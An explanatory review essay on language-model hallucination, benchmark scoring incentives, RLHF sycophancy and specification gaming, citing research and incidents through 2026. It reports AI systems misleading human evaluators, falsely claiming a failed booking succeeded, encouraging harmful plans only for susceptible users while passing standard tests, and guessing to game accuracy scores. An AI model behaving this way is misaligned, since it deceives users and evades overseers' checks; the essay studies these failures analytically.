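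Suppose that 90 percent of biographies give the subject's birthday and the other 10 percent say it is unknown. A model has to complete the biography of someone whose birthday was not in its training data. Its best prediction gives 10 percent to "unknown" and spreads the other 90 percent over 365 dates, about 0.25 percent each. If it samples from these probabilities, it will name a date nine times out of ten, and the date will almost always be wrong. A model that always wrote "unknown" would state no falsehoods, but it would score very poorly in training because it would give no probability to the dates that most biographies contain.

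For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

DeepSeek-V3 had also gone through the second stage, post-training, in which developers adjust a model to give useful and accurate answers. They often use people's ratings to do this, which can also teach the model to flatter users. The birthday example explains how invented facts arise, but not why some remain after post-training, which removes many falsehoods.

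### Three causes of a false answer

The simplest cause of false statements is that the model lacks the knowledge or skill to answer correctly. The fact may be missing from its data, or the model may represent the problem badly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems step by step, spelled the word out and correctly found one D.

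Models also state falsehoods because they imitate their training data, which contain misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model that predicts such text well will reproduce these claims. It has then met its training objective, and predicting the same data more accurately would not prevent them.

The third possible cause is how tests are scored. If a test gives no credit for "I don't know", a model that is unsure scores better by guessing, and developers who want high scores have a reason to prefer models that guess.

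These causes can combine, and a wrong answer alone doesn't show which of them produced it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a wrong answer need not come from guessing, and that automatic marking can reject a correct answer because it is missing from the list of accepted ones.

### Why pretraining produces errors even from true data

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that a pretrained model would make errors even if every sentence in its data were true. Their proof compares writing with an easier task, which is to classify statements as valid or invalid. In the classification test, half the statements are valid ones, drawn as they occur in the data, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability for it is above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the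 number of possible errors. They prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in classifying) − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid and how often those statements occur in the data.

In the invented biographies, the missing birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "unknown". The model gives each date a probability of 0.9 ÷ 365, or 0.247 percent, which is just below the cut-off of 1 ÷ 364, or 0.275 percent. It therefore classifies every date as invalid and only "unknown" as valid. This misclassifies the true dates, which make up 45 percent of the test. The model gives "unknown" a probability of 10 percent, which matches its frequency in the biographies, so δ is zero. By the theorem, the model must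 write a falsehood at least 2 × 45 − 0.5 = 89.5 percent of the time. The actual figure is 89.8 percent.

A related theorem links errors on facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, to how often each fact appears in the data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least roughly 20 percent of birthdays. This is because the number of facts seen once indicates how many the data missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

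The exact bound is weaker than that rule of thumb. It subtracts several terms, including (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, that term is almost 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18 percent.

The proofs assume error-free data and a finite set of plausible statements. The birthday theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and one way of writing it. Kalai and colleagues argue that real data would usually lead to more errors. Calibration is the assumption that limits the result most. Pretraining pushes the calibration error δ towards zero, but post-training need not keep it there. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4 found that reinforcement learning made a well-calibrated model less so.

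A model that avoids errors on unlearnable facts must be miscalibrated in this sense, but this is not a defect in a product meant to answer questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore need a separate argument to explain why finished products still state falsehoods.

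### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

That argument concerns benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If p is the chance that a guess is right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

Since p can't be negative, guessing never loses, and it gains whenever there is any chance of being right.

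Now suppose that a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score of a guess becomes

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying this by 1 − t gives p − t, so answering scores higher on average than saying "I don't know" only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3. A guess with a 50 percent chance of being right then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 point on average.

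| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds no credit for abstaining in four other well-known benchmarks. It adds that the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a blind guess is sometimes right. On open-ended questions, guessing improves the score only if the model has at least some idea of the answer.

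### From benchmark scores to model behaviour

A benchmark is not a training objective, and OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, training methods and models for release partly by their benchmark scores, so over many choices the scores act like an objective.

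In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) illustrate the incentive with two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors. A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose o4-mini, even though it states more falsehoods.

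OpenAI released GPT-5-mini anyway, so accuracy evidently isn't the only factor in which models are released. The papers don't measure how strong the selection effect is. To do that, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without a penalty for errors.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a language model has no mechanism for detecting when an answer lacks a basis in fact. On this view, a model rewarded for saying "I don't know" will only learn which kinds of question usually get that reply, and will keep inventing answers to other questions.

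This argument is surely right that a scoring rule can't supply missing knowledge. But its claim that models have no usable information about their own reliability is hard to reconcile with the experiment in the *Nature* article.

### Testing a rule that rewards abstention

Kalai and colleagues gave SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to four leading models. They then added a check in which the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains if they don't. The table shows results when the models weren't told how they would be scored. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

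| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by between a third and two-thirds, so comparing a model's answers helps identify which ones are likely to be wrong. The check can't catch an error the model makes twice, such as a misconception it has learned from many sources. It also reduced the number of right answers for every model, which would lower each model's score on an accuracy leaderboard.

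The scoring rule changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 comes last on accuracy, 12 percentage points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4. If each error subtracts a point, it scores 0.07 per question, ahead of GPT-5 (0.05) and Grok 4 (0.02).

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. With errors costing as much as right answers earned, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, without the check. Adding the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. (With no penalty, the researchers used a different version that picked the better of two answers, so the improvement there doesn't come from abstaining.)

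The models therefore adjusted to the rule, but not enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" every time.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting a method that reduces falsehoods. It doesn't show that such scores caused the guessing, because it changed the instructions and not the training. *I-CALM* (2026) also tries to encourage abstention through incentives in the prompt, without changing the model. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state how bad an error would be, so a model that does well with an open rubric may still guess in everyday use.

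Penalising errors during training also has risks. A score that rewards caution is still a proxy, and a useless model can satisfy it by always answering "I don't know", which avoids every penalty. If every attempt at a question gets the same score, reinforcement learning has no better attempt to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) addresses this kind of collapse.

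### Error rates in recent evaluations

Error rates depend heavily on the questions asked, so no single figure describes how often current models hallucinate. SimpleQA consists of difficult questions about obscure facts, so GPT-5's 44 percent error rate on it is a poor estimate of how often the model misleads people who ask about ordinary subjects.

*Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented names of bacteria-like species. The prompt asked the models to classify each species and explicitly allowed "NA" as a reply for unknown ones. In about a third of the 11,399 responses, the model classified a species that doesn't exist. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for GPT-5-nano to 92 percent for a small Llama model. GPT-5 correctly declined 97.5 percent of the time.

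GPT-5 was thus very good at declining to answer questions about made-up names when it was allowed to, but it answered almost half of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. The different instructions probably explain part of this contrast. It may also be easier to recognise a completely unfamiliar name than to notice gaps in one's knowledge of a real subject.

For newer models, the blog Live in the Future reports "hallucination rates" on the AA-Omniscience benchmark of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. These seem to be the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, since the blog also says that GPT-5.5 got 57 percent right, so it can't have been wrong 86 percent of the time. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly and declined about 6 percent. These second-hand figures deserve less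 weight than the *Nature* results, but they suggest that leading models still differ greatly in how readily they guess.

### Invented citations in court

Some of the best evidence of harm comes from court filings, because opposing lawyers and judges check citations and the courts publish what they find. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually citations of cases that don't exist. It also includes decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

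Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025. It held 1,398 by early May 2026. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill (2026). This growth doesn't show that models are getting less accurate, because more people use them, judges have learned what to look for, and nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contain no false citations.

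Tools built for legal research look up documents before answering, but a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) found that they still hallucinated in 17 to 33 percent of cases. Several entries in Charlotin's database name such tools.

Most offenders receive a warning or an order to explain themselves. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, reports 97 monetary sanctions and 59 disciplinary referrals in the 524 American instances from 2025. Appeals courts have been stricter in some cases. Vaquill reports that the Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each in March 2026, and that the Ninth Circuit fined two others $2,500 each in June and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

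Lawyers who file citations without reading them bear much of the blame for their own penalties, so harm to other people is stronger evidence. In a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence brief did not exist, and the lawyer filed more false citations after the court challenged him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment because of the lawyer's conduct, so his client lost the case. In October she ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, as National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) recounts.

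False citations have also affected legal decisions. Charlotin's database records that Georgia's highest court vacated a trial court's order in May 2026 in a case where both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on fabricated cases. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award that relied on nonexistent authorities. The same month, an Iowa appeals court treated a self-represented litigant's arguments as waived because they cited no valid authority.

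These cases show more clearly than most of the evidence on feeds that people ended up worse off, which is the fourth link. Even so, some litigants might have lost with genuine citations, and the New York judge punished a repeated refusal to check rather than a single mistake. The falsehood contributed to each outcome, but a person's failure to verify it was also necessary.

### Errors in answers about the news

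In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. That figure includes poor sourcing and missing context, and only about 20 percent of the answers had major accuracy problems.

The study measures errors in answers. The journalists didn't test what anyone believed afterwards, and readers might notice a mistake, check the source or forget the answer. The study therefore supports the third link, that people receive bad information, but it can't show that they were worse off than if they had searched the web or read a newspaper.

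### Which falsehoods an objective explains

Imitated misconceptions are the clearest case of a proxy diverging from its target. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including false claims, so it rewards the model for repeating those claims. Post-training has reduced such errors, but it has to counteract what pretraining rewarded.

When a model miscounts letters or gives a wrong birthday, the error is partly a capability failure, because the model lacks the information it needs. A better model, more data or a reliable database would correct such errors and also improve the model's predictions. But the missing information doesn't explain why the model gives a date at all. The pretraining objective explains part of this, since admissions of ignorance are rare in the text the model learns to imitate, and the mathematics behind this explanation is sound. Accuracy scores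 give developers a reason to leave the habit in place, but nobody has measured how much they contribute.

Invented citations are harder to classify. People mention published works repeatedly, so few references should appear only once in the data, and the birthday theorem gives little reason to expect errors in them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would, in which case the errors would reflect a lack of capability. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that this analysis does not separate capability from incentive. Its design compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer, so that the model's knowledge stays roughly constant while the honest response changes.

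Court records can prove that a falsehood did damage, but not that any training objective rewarded it. Under accuracy scoring, an invented legal case scores zero, the same as "I don't know." But the general habit of answering scores well, because some guesses are right.

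## Chatbots trained on user approval

Developers train most chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, in a process called preference training or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This process can reward anything people approve of, including answers that are false or bad for them. For example, a person may give a good rating to an answer that cites an invented court case if they don't look the case up. Accuracy benchmarks that check answers against a key can reward guessing, but they would give no credit for the invented case.

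### How preference training works

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. People first judge a set of the chatbot's answers, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, the chatbot writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

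A common way to turn comparisons into scores is to assume that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r is an answer's score. Suppose users describe a quarrel and the chatbot can either take their side or question it. If 60 percent of raters prefer the reply that takes the user's side, the reward model learns to score it about 0.41 higher.

The last step can turn this mild preference into a strong tendency. A chatbot that only maximised its score would take the user's side every time, so developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If that model gave the two replies equally often and the penalty has weight β, the best trade-off between score and penalty makes the odds of the agreeable reply 1.5^(1/β) to 1. The chatbot then takes the user's side 60 percent of the time when β is 1, matching the raters, and 98 percent of the time when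 β is 0.1.

The goal is a correct or helpful answer, but training relies on two proxies for it, the human rating and the reward model's imitation of that rating. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people short of time overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or flattering. A rater can tell at once whether an answer is confident and pleasant, but may not have time to check whether it is true.

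### Convincing without being correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this weakness by training small research models on two tasks and having people check the results. In the reading task, the model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. In the other task, it wrote a program. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had three minutes for each, and the 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

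The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer, using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
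| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the checks people tended to try. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and their mistakes misled people far less often.

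Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, so they could score how an argument sounded but not whether it was right. The code also cut the passages so short that the answering model lacked the information it needed in about 86 to 88 percent of cases.

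They corrected these problems for the version that used general user preferences, and also switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original. In another run, they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and shortened it for the answering model. That model learned little, but it didn't gain reward by becoming less accurate either, so the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

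Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions. People did accept more of the original models' wrong answers, but those models were trained on approval that carried almost no information about truth. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary preference training, where raters can usually check something. Its critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish the paid annotators used in standard preference training from a product's own users, and write that optimising for users' feedback has already caused this problem in a deployed system.

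### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented deployed case is an update to GPT-4o, then a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

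OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's second explanation, published on 2 May, described the training in more detail.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour, much as engagement weights shape a feed. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably added to the increase in sycophancy.

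The update also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal. The company's account shows that user approval was part of the objective, but not how much of the flattery came from it.

OpenAI's tests before release also relied on user approval. The model did well on the standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and patterns of use, so OpenAI was checking the model partly against the same kind of signal it had just used to train it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with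 the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers' impressions and let volunteers try some updates early. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when the figures from user trials looked good. In its first account, the company said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction may catch advice that people come to regret, but it still measures approval and would miss harm that users never connect to the chatbot.

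### Targeting susceptible users

A trial that averages over users can also miss behaviour directed at only a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, demonstrated this in simulation. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users and supplied the ratings, so no real person received the model's advice.

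In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Simulated users couldn't see what the tool had done and gave worse ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful plans, such as taking drugs or stealing, and it learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

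The researchers then made only 2 percent of the users in the second scenario susceptible, meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. The trained model used cues in users' background information to tell the two groups apart, encouraging harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and behaving properly with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original.

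This strategy follows from the objective. A model scores highest if it can distinguish the two groups, because giving everyone good advice loses approval from the 2 percent and encouraging everyone loses approval from the 98 percent. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to exploit this way, because the model usually has no information about the individual annotator who will rate it.

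The result depends on simulated users whom the researchers instructed to reward harmful replies. The researchers acknowledge that this feedback isn't representative of real users in every setting. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if a small group of users gives such feedback, but it doesn't measure how many real users do.

### Competing for an audience

Approval can also come from customers, voters or followers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the winning messages. In one version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

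The models' prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. The table shows the percentage of messages that another language model, GPT-4o, judged to have each fault before and after training with text feedback.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
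| Populism in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, which went from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. But under the same training, Llama's disinformation fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts also became more popular with the simulated audience.

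The gains in popularity were modest. The trained Qwen's social media posts beat those of its untrained version in about 57.5 percent of contests, where 50 percent would be a tie. The abstract also pairs some gains and faults from different models, so these pairs don't show a trade-off within a single model. For elections, it lists a 4.9 percent gain in votes from Llama beside a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation from Qwen with the other training method.

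El and Zou also tested the sales task on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. The gain in persuasiveness with simulated customers therefore carried over to humans. Nobody bought anything, and the researchers didn't measure whether the false details caused the preference. Some faults were small. One post counted as disinformation because it gave a death toll of 80 when the article said at least 78.

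### How sycophantic advice affects people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests of deployed models and experiments on people. The researchers first measured how often each of 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed something a user had done or planned to do.

On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48 percent higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases on average.

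On statements describing harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, the average endorsement rate was 47 percent, counting only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the act. A typical model gave a clear verdict on about 1,400 of the 6,560 statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set, which is still worrying.

In the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Another 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The researchers checked that the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

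| Effect of a sycophantic reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined conflict (two studies) | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. After critical replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after sycophantic ones. Sycophantic replies affected participants' judgement about equally whether they thought the advice came from a person or an AI, and whether its tone was warm or neutral. Cheng and colleagues infer that labelling the advice as AI-generated or making it sound less friendly is unlikely to help.

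People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted them more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use the chatbot again, even though the replies made them less willing to mend a relationship. This is good evidence that the advice people approve of is not always good advice. A developer who trained on those ratings would get a more sycophantic model.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the researchers compared endorsement with criticism, with no neutral reply. They had found that people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions immediately afterwards and didn't follow the relationships over time.

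### Reports of more serious harm

OpenAI conceded that sycophantic conversations can be unsettling and "cause distress". In its second account it also mentioned risks involving mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. These statements describe possible effects of such conversations in general, and OpenAI did not say in either account how many people the April update harmed.

Journalists have described more serious cases. A New York Times article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the April update. The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses Rolling Stone's accounts of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, but it treats them as anecdotes and raises the question of how often this happens. It also notes that the pattern predates the update, although its author believes the update made matters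 much worse.

The most serious claims appear in lawsuits. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 news report of a suit against OpenAI over a teenager's suicide as one of the cases linking sycophantic AI with self-harm. The suit's claims are one party's allegations. Establishing that preference training caused harm would require evidence that the chatbot's replies contributed to the death and that training on approval produced those replies.

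### How much comes from the original text

Some sycophancy may come from pretraining rather than from users' ratings. People often write replies that agree with the message they are answering, so a model that predicts text well may learn to match the views in a user's question. Such sycophancy would be a form of imitation, like repeating a common misconception, and removing users' ratings from training wouldn't eliminate it.

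Williams and colleagues cite evidence that preference training contributes to sycophancy, but say that how much it contributes compared with the pretraining text is "somewhat unclear". In their political scenario, the model already agreed with users often, and training on feedback made it agree more. The initial agreement could have come from pretraining or from earlier post-training, because the model had already been through both. A better test would measure sycophancy in the same model after pretraining and after each later stage of training.

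GPT-4o was already in use when it became noticeably more sycophantic after new post-training, so text from its original pretraining can't fully explain the change. That text may still explain some of the earlier flattery.

Developers can also produce sycophancy without collecting approval ratings, as a side effect of the personality they choose for a model. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper from April 2026 that found that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and make them more sycophantic.

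### Measurements and remedies in 2026

Newer tests examine several forms of sycophancy, because a model that corrects a false claim may still assure users that they behaved well. *SPINE* (2026) pressures models over many turns of conversation. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tests 106 models on questions that invite agreement, like the one in its title.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the same prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through both the consumer interface and the API. As the title indicates, the results differ, so an audit that uses only the API can misjudge what the public receives.

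One of its measures uses pairs of prompts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. If a model tells both people they did nothing wrong, its answers depend on who is asking. This measure avoids a difficulty with Reddit verdicts because the researchers don't have to decide who was right.

Developers can also include a measure of sycophancy in the training objective. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 describes a post-training reward signal aimed at sycophancy. This addresses the problem OpenAI identified in April 2025 more directly than a better release test would, but the new signal is also a proxy, so a model could learn to avoid the kinds of flattery the signal detects and keep others.

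In their simulation, Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the bad behaviour, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. They also mixed in standard safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data. The resulting models did better on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but still encouraged simulated users to carry out harmful plans.

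## Whether these cases are specification gaming

The GPT-4o update fits the usual idea of specification gaming well, because OpenAI added users' approval to the objective and then withdrew the model for flattering its users. The healthcare algorithm is harder to classify, although Hadshar uses it as her example of bias. The classification matters because it affects which remedy seems appropriate, and because Hadshar cites the deployed cases in an argument about more capable systems.

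### The argument for the label

A case is specification gaming if the system met its objective, people did not get the outcome they intended, and the difference came from how they specified the task. The last condition is necessary because a bad outcome can also follow from a good objective, as when a hospital picks the right patients for a programme that doesn't work.

Obermeyer and colleagues have strong evidence that the healthcare algorithm met its objective and that the specification was at fault. Black and white patients with equal scores had nearly equal costs, and changing only the label nearly doubled the Black share of the selected group. The intended outcome is open to dispute, since a health system might have wanted to find its most expensive patients.

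Engagement ranking also meets its objective, since people spend less time on a chronological feed. It is less clear that the resulting outrage was unintended. Facebook said it wanted meaningful interactions, and outrage failed that standard. But in 2020 the company left more objectionable posts in the feed to keep people from visiting less often, so engagement was evidently a goal too.

Only some hallucinations count as specification gaming. Repeating a popular misconception counts because it meets the training objective, but miscounting the letters in a word is a failure of capability. When a model invents court cases, at most its general habit of guessing is specification gaming.

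Sycophancy is the case with the clearest evidence that the behavior was unintended, because the developer itself rejected it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites the sycophancy of OpenAI's chat models as reward hacking that persists despite attempts to prevent it. The evidence about the cause is weaker, because users' ratings were only one of several possible sources of the flattery.

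### Whether gaming requires a loophole

Krakovna introduced her list of cases in a 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She called the category "somewhat vague" but meant it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A cost predictor does not fit that description, because its developers asked for predictions of cost and received them. The researchers who trained the CoastRunners boat, by contrast, did not expect it to circle a lagoon. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses a similarly narrow concept, in which an agent earns a high reward by exploiting weaknesses in how it is evaluated.

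One reply is that the 2020 definition does not require a system to have "exploited" anything. It concerns only whether the behaviour satisfies the objective and whether it achieves the intended outcome. On this reading, the healthcare algorithm qualifies if the intended outcome was to find sick patients.

But that definition would also cover many things that involve no AI. At the invented hospital, a clerk who sorted patients by last year's bills would produce the same ranking as the perfect model. If the clerk's sorting counts as specification gaming, we can't conclude much about what learning systems tend to do from the cases that fit the definition.

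It helps to separate a faulty objective from behaviour that exploits it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide faulty objectives into three kinds:

- Misweighting gives the right considerations the wrong importance. Facebook's emoji weights may be an example.
- Ontological misspecification uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, as when cost stands for illness.
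- Scope misspecification measures the right thing in only some places or at some times. Police records that depend on where officers patrolled are similar.

In simulations that trained agents on nine faulty objectives, only five of the objectives made the agents do worse on the target. A fault in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will exploit it. The healthcare algorithm clearly had a misspecified objective, but "gaming" also implies that the system exploited the fault, and this algorithm only predicted the label it was trained to predict.

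### Whose intention counts

A more serious objection is that the objective may have suited the organisations that chose it. Obermeyer and Mullainathan make this point in a conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), published nine months before the *Science* paper. They attribute the bias to the objective rather than to a badly measured label. The cost records were accurate, but hospitals and insurers focused on cost, while society also cares about health. They write that, from the private perspective, cost was "being appropriately optimized". They call the result an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the decision-makers.

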